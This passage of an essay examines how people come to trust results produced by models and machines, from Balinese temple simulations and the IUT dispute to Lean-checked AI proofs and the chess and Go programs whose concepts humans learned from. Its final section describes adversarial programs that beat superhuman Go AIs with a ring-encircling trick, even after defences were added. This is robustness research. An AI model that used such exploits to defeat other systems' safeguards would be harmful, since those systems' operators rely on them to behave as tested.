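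The dispute doesn't affect the explanation of pest control, because insects would starve in an empty field whether a king or a farmers' meeting had ordered it emptied. It does matter for the third computer experiment, because the copying rule is supposed to show that the system could arise without anyone in charge. If kings laid out much of the system, the experiment shows how it could have arisen but not how it did, at least in Mengwi.

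### Reading a purpose into a ceremony

Vayda also criticised Lansing for what he called "consequence explanations", which account for an institution by its useful effects. Temple meetings may reduce pests without existing for that purpose, just as a weekly market may spread news even if nobody founded it to do so. Stefan Helmreich, an anthropologist who has studied scientists who build simulations, objected in 1999 that Lansing's models left out kings, colonial officials and the modern state, and so made the temple networks look like a natural adaptation. *Remodeling Environments* (Littlejohn, Boy and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that models contain assumptions about what counts as data, and that people may then mistake their output for an objective description.

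Lansing and Kremer's program represents a temple as a list of subaks with the same planting dates. It leaves out the offerings, priests and goddess, so it cannot show whether any of them matter. The simulated harvests would have been identical if the irrigation office had issued the same 14 schedules. The results therefore support planting in medium-sized blocks, but they don't show that temples are a better way to arrange this than any other.

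Wei and colleagues report that the sequence of rituals differed between regions and did not always match the work in the fields. But the rituals may help in ways the program leaves out. Brooks and colleagues suggest that shared ceremonies strengthen solidarity and reduce the need to punish people who steal water. Researchers could test this by comparing subaks that coordinate through temples with subaks that coordinate through officials, provided both groups plant in blocks of similar size.

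### The dismissal and the admiration

The officials made a false dismissal when they rejected the coordinated schedule. They could have asked what would happen to water and pests if hundreds of farmers stopped planting by a common calendar, even without believing in the goddess or understanding the trade-off. They could have found out by running a trial in one valley before the whole region changed. The possible effect on water was by itself a reason for caution, and the critics' arguments about planthoppers and kings don't weaken it. It is still uncertain how much of the loss to pests came from abandoning the calendar, because the new seeds and insecticides arrived in the same years.

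Admirers soon claimed more than the evidence supports. Hinduism Today's *Bali's Water Temples Rescued by Computers* (1989) said that two scientists and a Macintosh had proved "the scientific merit" of the goddess's system. The Santa Fe Institute called the scale of coordination "globally optimal". But Lansing and Kremer compared only seven arrangements, while 172 subaks could arrange their planting dates in more than 10¹⁸⁵ ways even if planting could start only once a month. Each subak in their model also stops searching once no neighbour does better, so it can miss better arrangements. NAFA's description of *The Goddess and the Computer*, a film that Lansing co-directed, ranks Balinese farming among the most stable and efficient systems "on the planet", although the model simulated no farms outside Bali.

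Wei and colleagues write that the terraces produced grain for more than 1,000 years without yields falling, but nobody has harvest records that would show this. Lansing told Rethink that flooding the fields after harvest "has for centuries eliminated pest outbreaks", but his paper with Miller cites Balinese and Dutch colonial sources on devastating plagues of rats.

UNESCO made the subak landscape a World Heritage Site in 2012, and in its declaration it praised a "system of democratic and egalitarian farming practices". The computer model cannot support that description, because it does not include lords, landless labourers or votes.

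## Mathematical proofs written in concepts few people share

Balinese officials threw out a calendar that came with no statement about farming for them to test. Mathematicians did have a precise statement to test in August 2012, when Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers on his website that ended in a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. But hardly any number theorists could follow the argument, which took more than 500 pages and used concepts that he had largely invented himself.

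### The abc conjecture

If two positive whole numbers *a* and *b* have no common factor and *c* is their sum, the *radical* is the product of the primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, with each prime used only once. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so the radical is 330, far more than 15. The radical is usually larger than *c*, but 3 + 125 = 128 is an exception. Since 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, and the radical is 30.

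The conjecture limits how often this can happen. If it is true, then for any exponent above 1, only finitely many sums have a *c* larger than the radical raised to that exponent. For an exponent of 1.1, the sum 3 + 125 = 128 is one of them, because 30 to the power 1.1 is about 42. With an exponent of exactly 1, the statement would be false, because the sums 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81, 1 + 728 = 729 and so on through the powers of 9 all have a radical smaller than *c*. *abc triples* (2014) therefore describes the conjecture, if true, as "only barely true". Its many consequences include Fermat's last theorem, with at most finitely many exceptions.

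### The disputed corollary

Mochizuki calls his method *inter-universal Teichmüller theory*, or IUT. Readers have to learn new objects such as "Hodge theaters" and "prime-strips", and the four papers build on earlier ones going back to 1995. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) describes the resulting deadlock, in which mathematicians will not study the papers seriously until they are confident that the theory is correct, and cannot become confident without studying them.

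He also gives a simplified model of the main idea. It starts with two copies of the whole numbers and pairs each number in the second copy with its *N*th power in the first. If *N* is 2, the pairing preserves multiplication, since 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36, but not addition, since 2 + 3 = 5 would become 4 + 9 = 25. It also doubles the logarithm of every number, which is roughly its number of digits. Mochizuki designed IUT to describe both copies at once so that this stretching causes only a small error. A certain size *h*, multiplied by *N*, would then be at most *h* plus that error. With the invented values of 10 for *N* and 18 for the error, 10*h* is at most *h* + 18, so *h* cannot exceed 2. The abc conjecture follows from a bound of this kind.

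Mochizuki makes the comparison in Corollary 3.12 of his third paper. In March 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, went to Kyoto to discuss it with him, and they reported afterwards that the corollary had no proof. They argued that Mochizuki's reasoning doesn't require the copies to be different, so one should be able to put every measurement on one scale. But converting to one scale undoes the stretching. In the example, the inequality then becomes *h* ≤ *h* + 18, which is true of every number and so puts no limit on *h*.

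Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had misread his concepts by merging copies that the theory must keep apart. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) still devotes a section to this point. His papers on the theory came out in 2021 in a journal that his institute publishes. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in judging them.

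Several colleagues who have studied IUT with Mochizuki say they understand and accept it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who get stuck at Corollary 3.12 will probably give up, and supporters can then say they never understood the theory. Those who stay would agree whether or not the proof of the corollary was sound.

### What a proof checker does

A formal check of a proof does not depend on agreement among mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) identifies Lean as the program mathematicians use most for formal checking.

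The slides *Lean*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, show how to prove that 3 is odd. A number *n* is odd if there is a *k* for which *n* = 2*k* + 1. If someone supplies *k* = 1, Lean confirms that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If they supply *k* = 2, Lean rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. In a longer proof, a small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks every step in the same mechanical way, regardless of whether a professor or an AI model wrote the steps and whether anyone can follow them.

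Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he had "some small lingering doubts". According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof with only minor corrections, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it.

Formalising a proof used to be very slow. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 AI models became able to do this work. Anthropic's model wrote a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a more modern proof, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the model followed an exposition from 1995. So mathematicians already knew the ideas, and they lose little by not reading the 13 million lines.

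The kernel can also have faults. Another post on Buzzard's Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), mentions a *soundness bug* in Lean, a flaw that could let a false proof through. Running the proof through an independently written checker makes an undetected error much less likely, but it does not help with the other weak point, the statement at the top of the file.

### Whether the statement says what people think

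In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers, the whole numbers from 0 upwards. Lean requires subtraction of two natural numbers to give a natural number, and −1 isn't one, so by convention the result is 0. This does not make Lean inconsistent, because its minus sign stands for an operation that matches ordinary subtraction when the first number is at least as large as the second and gives 0 otherwise. Readers who assume that it means ordinary subtraction will misinterpret it.

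Suppose someone writes in Lean that exactly one natural number *x* satisfies *x* − 3 = 0. This is true in school arithmetic but false in Lean, where 0, 1, 2 and 3 all satisfy the equation, and Lean's kernel would accept a proof that it is false. A reader who saw only the familiar symbols might think that a computer had refuted school arithmetic.

If someone formalising the abc conjecture forgot to require that *a* and *b* have no common factor, then 2 + 2 = 4, 4 + 4 = 8, 8 + 8 = 16 and so on would count. Each of these sums has a radical of 2, so infinitely many sums would exceed the limit, and a short, valid proof would appear to disprove the conjecture. Someone could also make the statement too weak by declaring the exponent to be a natural number. The smallest exponent above 1 would then be 2, and a proof would not cover exponents such as 1.1.

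In a similar example, Buzzard wrote a plausible two-line version of Fermat's last theorem that is false because it lets all three numbers be 0. Lean accepts the statement as grammatical, although it would never accept a proof of it.

How much a person has to read depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's last theorem is enormous, but the theorem takes one line and uses only arithmetic. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the distribution of primes. Mathlib, the shared library that more than 700 people have built for Lean, already had a short definition of it when an AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026. Other statements need objects that Mathlib lacks.

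| Result | Lean code beyond Mathlib | What a person must read to trust the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's last theorem | 13 million lines | One line |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | A few lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines, with no proof | Those 10,000 lines |

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no wrong definition dropped a group from the list, because the theorem would then have been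 false and no proof could have passed. But a definition that let in groups that don't belong would have made the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so the proof is not good evidence against that mistake.

### Putting IUT into Lean

A formal check could settle the dispute over Corollary 3.12 if someone managed to write the disputed step in Lean. Mochizuki's group and Project LANA are both trying. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes LANA as a collaboration between scholars in Japan, the Netherlands and Canada.

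LANA published an interim report in July 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many LANA members could not see how the corollary follows from Theorem 3.11, the result just before it. The original papers treat two calculations of the same quantity as "tautologically equivalent" but do not clearly explain why. The team suspended judgement because it could not tell whether the proof had a gap or its members had not understood the theory deeply enough.

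The report also examines the 2018 objection. A reader quotes the relevant passages in the comments on Woit (2026), *Various and Sundry*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that their one-scale comparison is useless for proving abc. Mochizuki agrees too, and had answered that this happens "whenever one works within a single holomorphic structure/ring theory". The disagreement is over whether his proof makes that comparison. LANA thinks it makes a different comparison, which depends on a condition that the team calls "not manifestly false" but cannot prove.

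Woit, who says he is not an expert, sees little difference from 2018. He says the gap is where Scholze and Stix said it was, and concludes that the journal published "a proof with a gap". But if LANA's reading of the papers is right, its finding corrects the reason Scholze and Stix gave. The finding also carries some weight because the project's leader, Fumiharu Kato, had written a popular book that presented IUT sympathetically, so he was unlikely to have been looking for a reason to reject it.

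The mathematician Kirti Joshi takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025). The proof of abc compares many distinct versions of arithmetic, and Joshi says Mochizuki never clearly showed that these versions exist. He credits Scholze and Stix with noticing this problem, but thinks they were wrong to conclude that the versions cannot exist. Mochizuki has rejected Joshi's work as well.

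By April 2026 Mochizuki's group had written "skeletal" Lean code for the last part of the disputed step. He considers the logic "rather simple" and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. The code starts from an intermediate result he calls 3.11.5, which does not appear in the original papers. He did not think the code was detailed enough to release publicly. Such a skeleton can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but a sceptic could still doubt that Mochizuki's objects satisfy them. To settle that in Lean, someone would have to define the objects and prove that they satisfy the assumptions.

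For now, it isn't obvious that mathematicians who decline to accept the proof are rejecting a correct one. They can doubt Corollary 3.12 and still expect the abc conjecture to be true. The journal told readers that the step was proved when it accepted the papers, but eight years after the Kyoto meeting nobody has given outsiders an argument for it that they can follow.

### The machine-written proofs of autumn 2026

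On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written about 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* traces the three withdrawals to a misplaced minus sign in algebraic geometry.

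None of those three papers came with Lean code. About 45 percent of the 722 do, according to Xena, and the kernel catches mistakes like sign errors. But of the 290 theorems that have Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. Readers who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "the computer checked this theorem" would have been wrong in about one case in eight.

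The proof of the Riemann hypothesis left even less for people to read. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on 20 November about a proof he had discovered with the company's model Claude. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its library announced their "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

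Machine-written proofs can be short. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. An *operator* moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. For example, a rotation about a vertical axis leaves that axis in place. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting of quantum mechanics, must have an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that has no others. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and that a formal version had passed proof checkers. Specialists can therefore follow the argument themselves as well as rely on the check.

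Five days later Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, again working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and many other famous statements in number theory. When Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported the news on 8 December, he had released only the Lean statements. Each was followed by the word "sorry", which Lean programmers use to mark a missing proof. Outsiders could check whether Alpöge had stated abc correctly, but not whether he had proved it. He said the proofs would be out soon.

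If a proof of the abc conjecture that doesn't use IUT passes a proof assistant's kernel, it will settle the conjecture but not the argument about IUT. An unsound proof can have a true conclusion, so Mochizuki's supporters could not count the new proof as evidence for Corollary 3.12.

### What mathematicians can read

Many mathematicians found OpenAI's papers unpleasant to read. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics told Quanta Magazine that a paper about a three-dimensional tile contained new ideas but was "unnecessarily difficult to read", and he guessed that most of the others were similar. Mihalis Dafermos, who works on the mathematics of black holes, had the more serious complaint that several papers in his field were too vague to count as proofs anyone could verify, so he could not point to an error in them.

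An algebraic topologist said that this forces people in the field either to check everything or to concede that all the conjectures are proved. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like "raw data" for now. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning, was more enthusiastic and said that the release clearly included major advances. These judgements are compatible. If a vague paper comes with a faithful formal proof, its theorem is true even though the exposition is poor. Without a formal proof, the paper gives its readers very little.

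The Riemann proof poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* calls it unreadable to humans. But mathematicians want more than a yes-or-no answer. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge, the audience packed the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

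Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, separates verifying a proof from "canonising" it. Work remains after a proof is verified. For example, an AI system's formal proof for the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions ran to about 500,000 lines, and later pruning cut it to about 200,000. Shortening a proof helps people find the parts that matter, though it does not make anyone understand them.

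The new concepts may be the harder part. Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, defines a concept as anything that changes how people search for a solution. His example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Trying arrangements one by one teaches a solver almost nothing. But each domino covers one black and one white square. The two missing corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of one colour remain and 32 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover them all.

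Asvin G. argued that AI systems could not invent an idea like the colouring while working on a problem, because the concepts they search with stay fixed. Alpöge's account of the abc work suggests otherwise. "The key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition", he wrote, and once they had it, "everything was ready". He did not say whether Claude or one of the people found it. If the definition does help solve a whole family of problems, mathematicians will want to learn it even more than they want the proofs.

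### Whether a verified proof gives its readers knowledge

Mathematicians now treat the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, with good reason, even though nobody has read all 17 million lines of the proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no mathematician can check every result personally, so they have always relied on people and journals they trust. If a reader can know that a theorem is true on a referee's word, they should also be able to know it from a kernel that checks every step, provided that somebody competent has read the theorem's statement.

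In 1979, after two mathematicians had used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that when no person can survey a proof, belief in the theorem rests partly on evidence about a machine. He argued that this makes it more like belief in the result of an experiment. That seems right, but belief in a 500-page human proof also rests on evidence about its author and referees. The IUT papers passed their referees, but mathematicians still disagree about whether they contain a proof.

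So readers of a verified proof can know that the theorem is true, and they can use it. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding a line of the Lean code. But they don't know why the theorem is true. The chessboard shows why this matters. A program could try every arrangement of dominoes, and a reader could trust the result for that one board. Someone who understands the colouring also knows the answer for a board 100 squares wide, and can see that the colouring would not rule out a tiling if one black and one white square were removed instead.

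Yehuda Rav, a mathematician and philosopher, imagined in 1999 an oracle that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement was true. He thought it would be a disaster for the subject, because mathematicians get their methods and concepts from proofs, and a list of true statements would contain neither. A verified proof in Lean is better than Rav's oracle because it contains the argument, for anyone able to extract it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if people come to understand the ideas in OpenAI's papers, mathematicians will do all sorts of new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that human understanding would be unnecessary for anyone happy to leave that to AI models as well.

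A learning check would show whether mathematicians have absorbed a machine's idea. Someone who thinks they understand the definition behind the abc work could try it on a problem that neither Alpöge nor Claude has solved, and others could see whether it helps. Few people have had time to attempt this in mathematics, but researchers have run this kind of test in chess, teaching a program's concepts to grandmasters.

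## AlphaZero: teaching a machine's chess concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn a machine's concept, because researchers can take plenty of fresh problems from games and mark the answers at once. The machine here is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. In each position, a neural network gives every legal move a probability and estimates how the game will end. A search procedure uses those numbers to explore promising lines several moves deep before the program moves. Training repeatedly adjusted the network to bring its probabilities and estimates closer to the search results and to how the games had ended.

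Nothing in this process forces the network to represent chess as people do, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the network's internal activity. The overlap is probably only partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent on a yes-or-no question if both answers were equally common. The deeper layers may have lost those concepts, or may hold them in a form the researchers' method could not read.

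In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero also has concepts that no human player has, and whether the best players could learn them.

### A concept as a direction

The published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that has to help someone solve a task and should contain nothing irrelevant. The researchers looked for concepts as directions in the network's activity.

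For every position, layer 19 of the network produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. A *concept vector* is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept.

To find the weights, the researchers compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that its search rejected. As an invented example, suppose the layer had only three activations, which were 5, 2 and 1 after the chosen move and 1, 2 and 4 after the rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 score the chosen move 5 and the rejected move 1. Weights of 1, 0 and −1 also separate the two, but the method selects the first set because its weights have a smaller total, ignoring signs. In the real calculation, the chosen line has to score higher at every step than several rejected lines that branch off at different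 moves. Keeping the total small makes most of the weights zero. If a plan works by avoiding something, the chosen line has to score lower instead.

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers chose positions in which two versions of the program selected different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent of the points against the weaker.

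Schut and colleagues chose where in the network to look for concepts by running positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through it and counting the independent directions in which its activity varied. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The 5 percent difference suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but a direction of variation need not be a useful idea. They acknowledge that some concepts may not correspond to a single direction, and their method would miss those.

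### Two filters

Most of the vectors were useless for teaching. Some captured familiar ideas, and others applied to a single position. The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they collected positions in which the same vector separated the line AlphaZero chose from one it rejected. The earlier version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the vectors.

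Pupils trained on a concept learned it faster than pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit came from studying more instructive material, not from the concept itself.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from directions found in human games, and then from directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately at every number of directions tested. This removed 27.1 percent of the vectors that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

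A concept that passes the second filter is missing from the way grandmasters play, but they may still know it. For example, they may avoid an idea they understand well because it is too hard to carry out with the clock running.

### The grandmasters' test

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. They got no names or descriptions for the concepts, so they had to work out from the examples what the puzzles had in common.

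| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four players improved, and together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently without accounting for the missing puzzle. Of the 13 concepts, players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

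In one puzzle the grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This apparently pointless detour mattered because the pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. A second puzzle for the same concept also began with a quiet move, which prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

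Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats to achieve long-term positional goals, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two examples share. The grandmaster may therefore have learned to use a concept that neither the player nor the researchers could put into words.

### What the scores leave open

The study had no control group of grandmasters. Some of the machine pupils trained on random positions for comparison, but every grandmaster studied the concepts that the final test covered. They could have improved just because they had learned to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. That is plausible, but the first player's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that players could still have learned to look harder for them.

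A better design would test each grandmaster on puzzles from both taught and untaught concepts, before and after the study phase. If the grandmasters had only learned to expect odd moves, they would improve on both. Researchers would need about 70 final puzzles of each kind, compared with the 51 in the whole study, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain as large as the one reported.

The average gain is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports a gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, and with that much variation the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. A gain of 0.85 would still arise by chance only about one time in fifty, but this calculation can't distinguish learning a concept from practice or a change of attitude.

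The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched what AlphaZero would have played, so a grandmaster who found another good move got no credit. They also did not report whether the players won more games afterwards.

### Michie's criterion

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for this kind of teaching, which Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. A weak machine learner gets better at a task as it sees more data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An *ultra-strong* one has to improve people's performance on new cases beyond what they would achieve by studying the examples alone. The criterion is people's performance, not whether an explanation sounds clear or makes them feel enlightened. The grandmasters did improve on new cases, but nobody measured how much they would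 have gained by studying the puzzles without AlphaZero's lines, so the study meets only half the standard.

The comparison with unaided study matters because an explanation can make people perform worse. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) tested people on simple two-person games. Learners who received a machine's theory of the game did better than those who taught themselves if the theory was simple enough to absorb. When it was too complex, they did significantly worse than people with no help.

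The 2025 trial tested whether language models could write the explanations. A program had learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four, while one that separates a single fault from the rest usually leaves seven. Several language models turned the program's logical rules into plain English, and three models acting as judges rated the results above templates that experts had written for earlier studies.

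Ai and colleagues then compared 40 people who taught themselves, 62 who received the models' explanations and 42 who received short explanations by experts. All the participants chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, since groups of 40 and 62 have a good chance of revealing a difference only if it exceeds about half a standard deviation.

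Among the 56 people who had done well on the first problem, the experts' explanations gave a clear advantage in the circuit task and the models' explanations gave none. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The researchers suggest that length explains the difference, since the experts stated the main rule briefly while the models wrote well-organised but wordy text.

The models that wrote these explanations date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones may teach much better. The trial's evidence about judging is harder to dismiss. For one task, the AI judges gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the circuit's structure and would have taught people a wrong strategy. Human experts had to remove these explanations before the trial began.

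### Predicting the machine's answer

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want language models to teach their concepts in conversation, adapting to what each person already knows. They concede that this depends on a cooperative model and is less suited to potentially deceptive ones. To test the teaching, they propose asking people to predict how a machine concept applies to new examples. For example, a player who had studied "superhuman chess concept 23" would say whether the concept was present in unfamiliar positions, and the researchers would compare those answers with the machine's.

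This would show whether someone had learned the concept or only learned to expect strange moves, which the grandmasters' puzzles could not show. If half of 20 positions showed the concept, someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. When researchers cannot obtain the machine's answer, Kim and colleagues would instead use results, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating rises.

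Good predictions show that a person has acquired the machine's concept, while a higher rating shows that something they learned is useful.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Much more evidence about results comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that had learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a kind of contact play that players learn to make on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move turned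 out to be excellent, so they would have been wrong to dismiss it.

A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver says it rediscovered the corner openings people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study and play those new openings.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after KataGo's best move. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply. The first move in a game to depart from every earlier game improved by an average of 1.11 points on the researchers' index, and all other moves improved by 0.60. These departures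 scored 0.61 points worse than other moves before 2016 and 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Memorising the program's moves could explain some of this improvement, but players also seem to have learned something general. About 40 percent of all moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60 percent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 percent of games are unique by move 21, which leaves nothing to memorise. Players also responded better when an opponent strayed from the program's preferred line.

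A before-and-after comparison could still reflect some other change in professional Go. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps rule this out. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also cites a separate analysis in which move quality rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with younger players gaining more.

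### The ring of stones

KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used as their measure, turned out to have a serious flaw. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Human amateurs could beat this new program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The best-known version of the winning trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones and then to surround the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and the attacker then captured the whole ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Other superhuman programs had the same weakness.

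Ratings did not reveal this weakness. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports an Elo of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, while no human has exceeded 3,900. Taken literally, that gap means the best human in history would win about one game in 1,600. But a rating only summarises results against the opponents a program has played. KataGo had learned mainly by playing itself, and a program that misjudges rings would have trouble exploiting the same mistake by its opponent. Human opponents had little reason to try such an odd plan.

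KataGo's record was good evidence that it judged groups correctly in the positions that normally arise. Anyone who took it as proof that KataGo's concept of a safe group was sound made a false endorsement, because the concept agreed with the rules of Go for nearly every group but failed for ring-shaped ones.

A learning check would not have caught the error. A student who had learned KataGo's concept of a safe group would have had to call the doomed ring safe to get a perfect score on the test that Kim and colleagues propose. The measurements by Shin and colleagues are probably not much affected, because they cover only the first 60 moves of each game, when large rings are rare, though a professional who used a move to save a ring might have scored lower for it.

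KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each. The new attackers won 91 percent of games against the version of KataGo trained on the extra positions, 81 percent against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78 percent against a program built on a different kind of network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but most of the reliable new attacks also used rings. The extra training had taught the networks to handle the rings they had seen, without giving them a concept of safety that worked for rings in general.

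## Reading the internal concepts of language models

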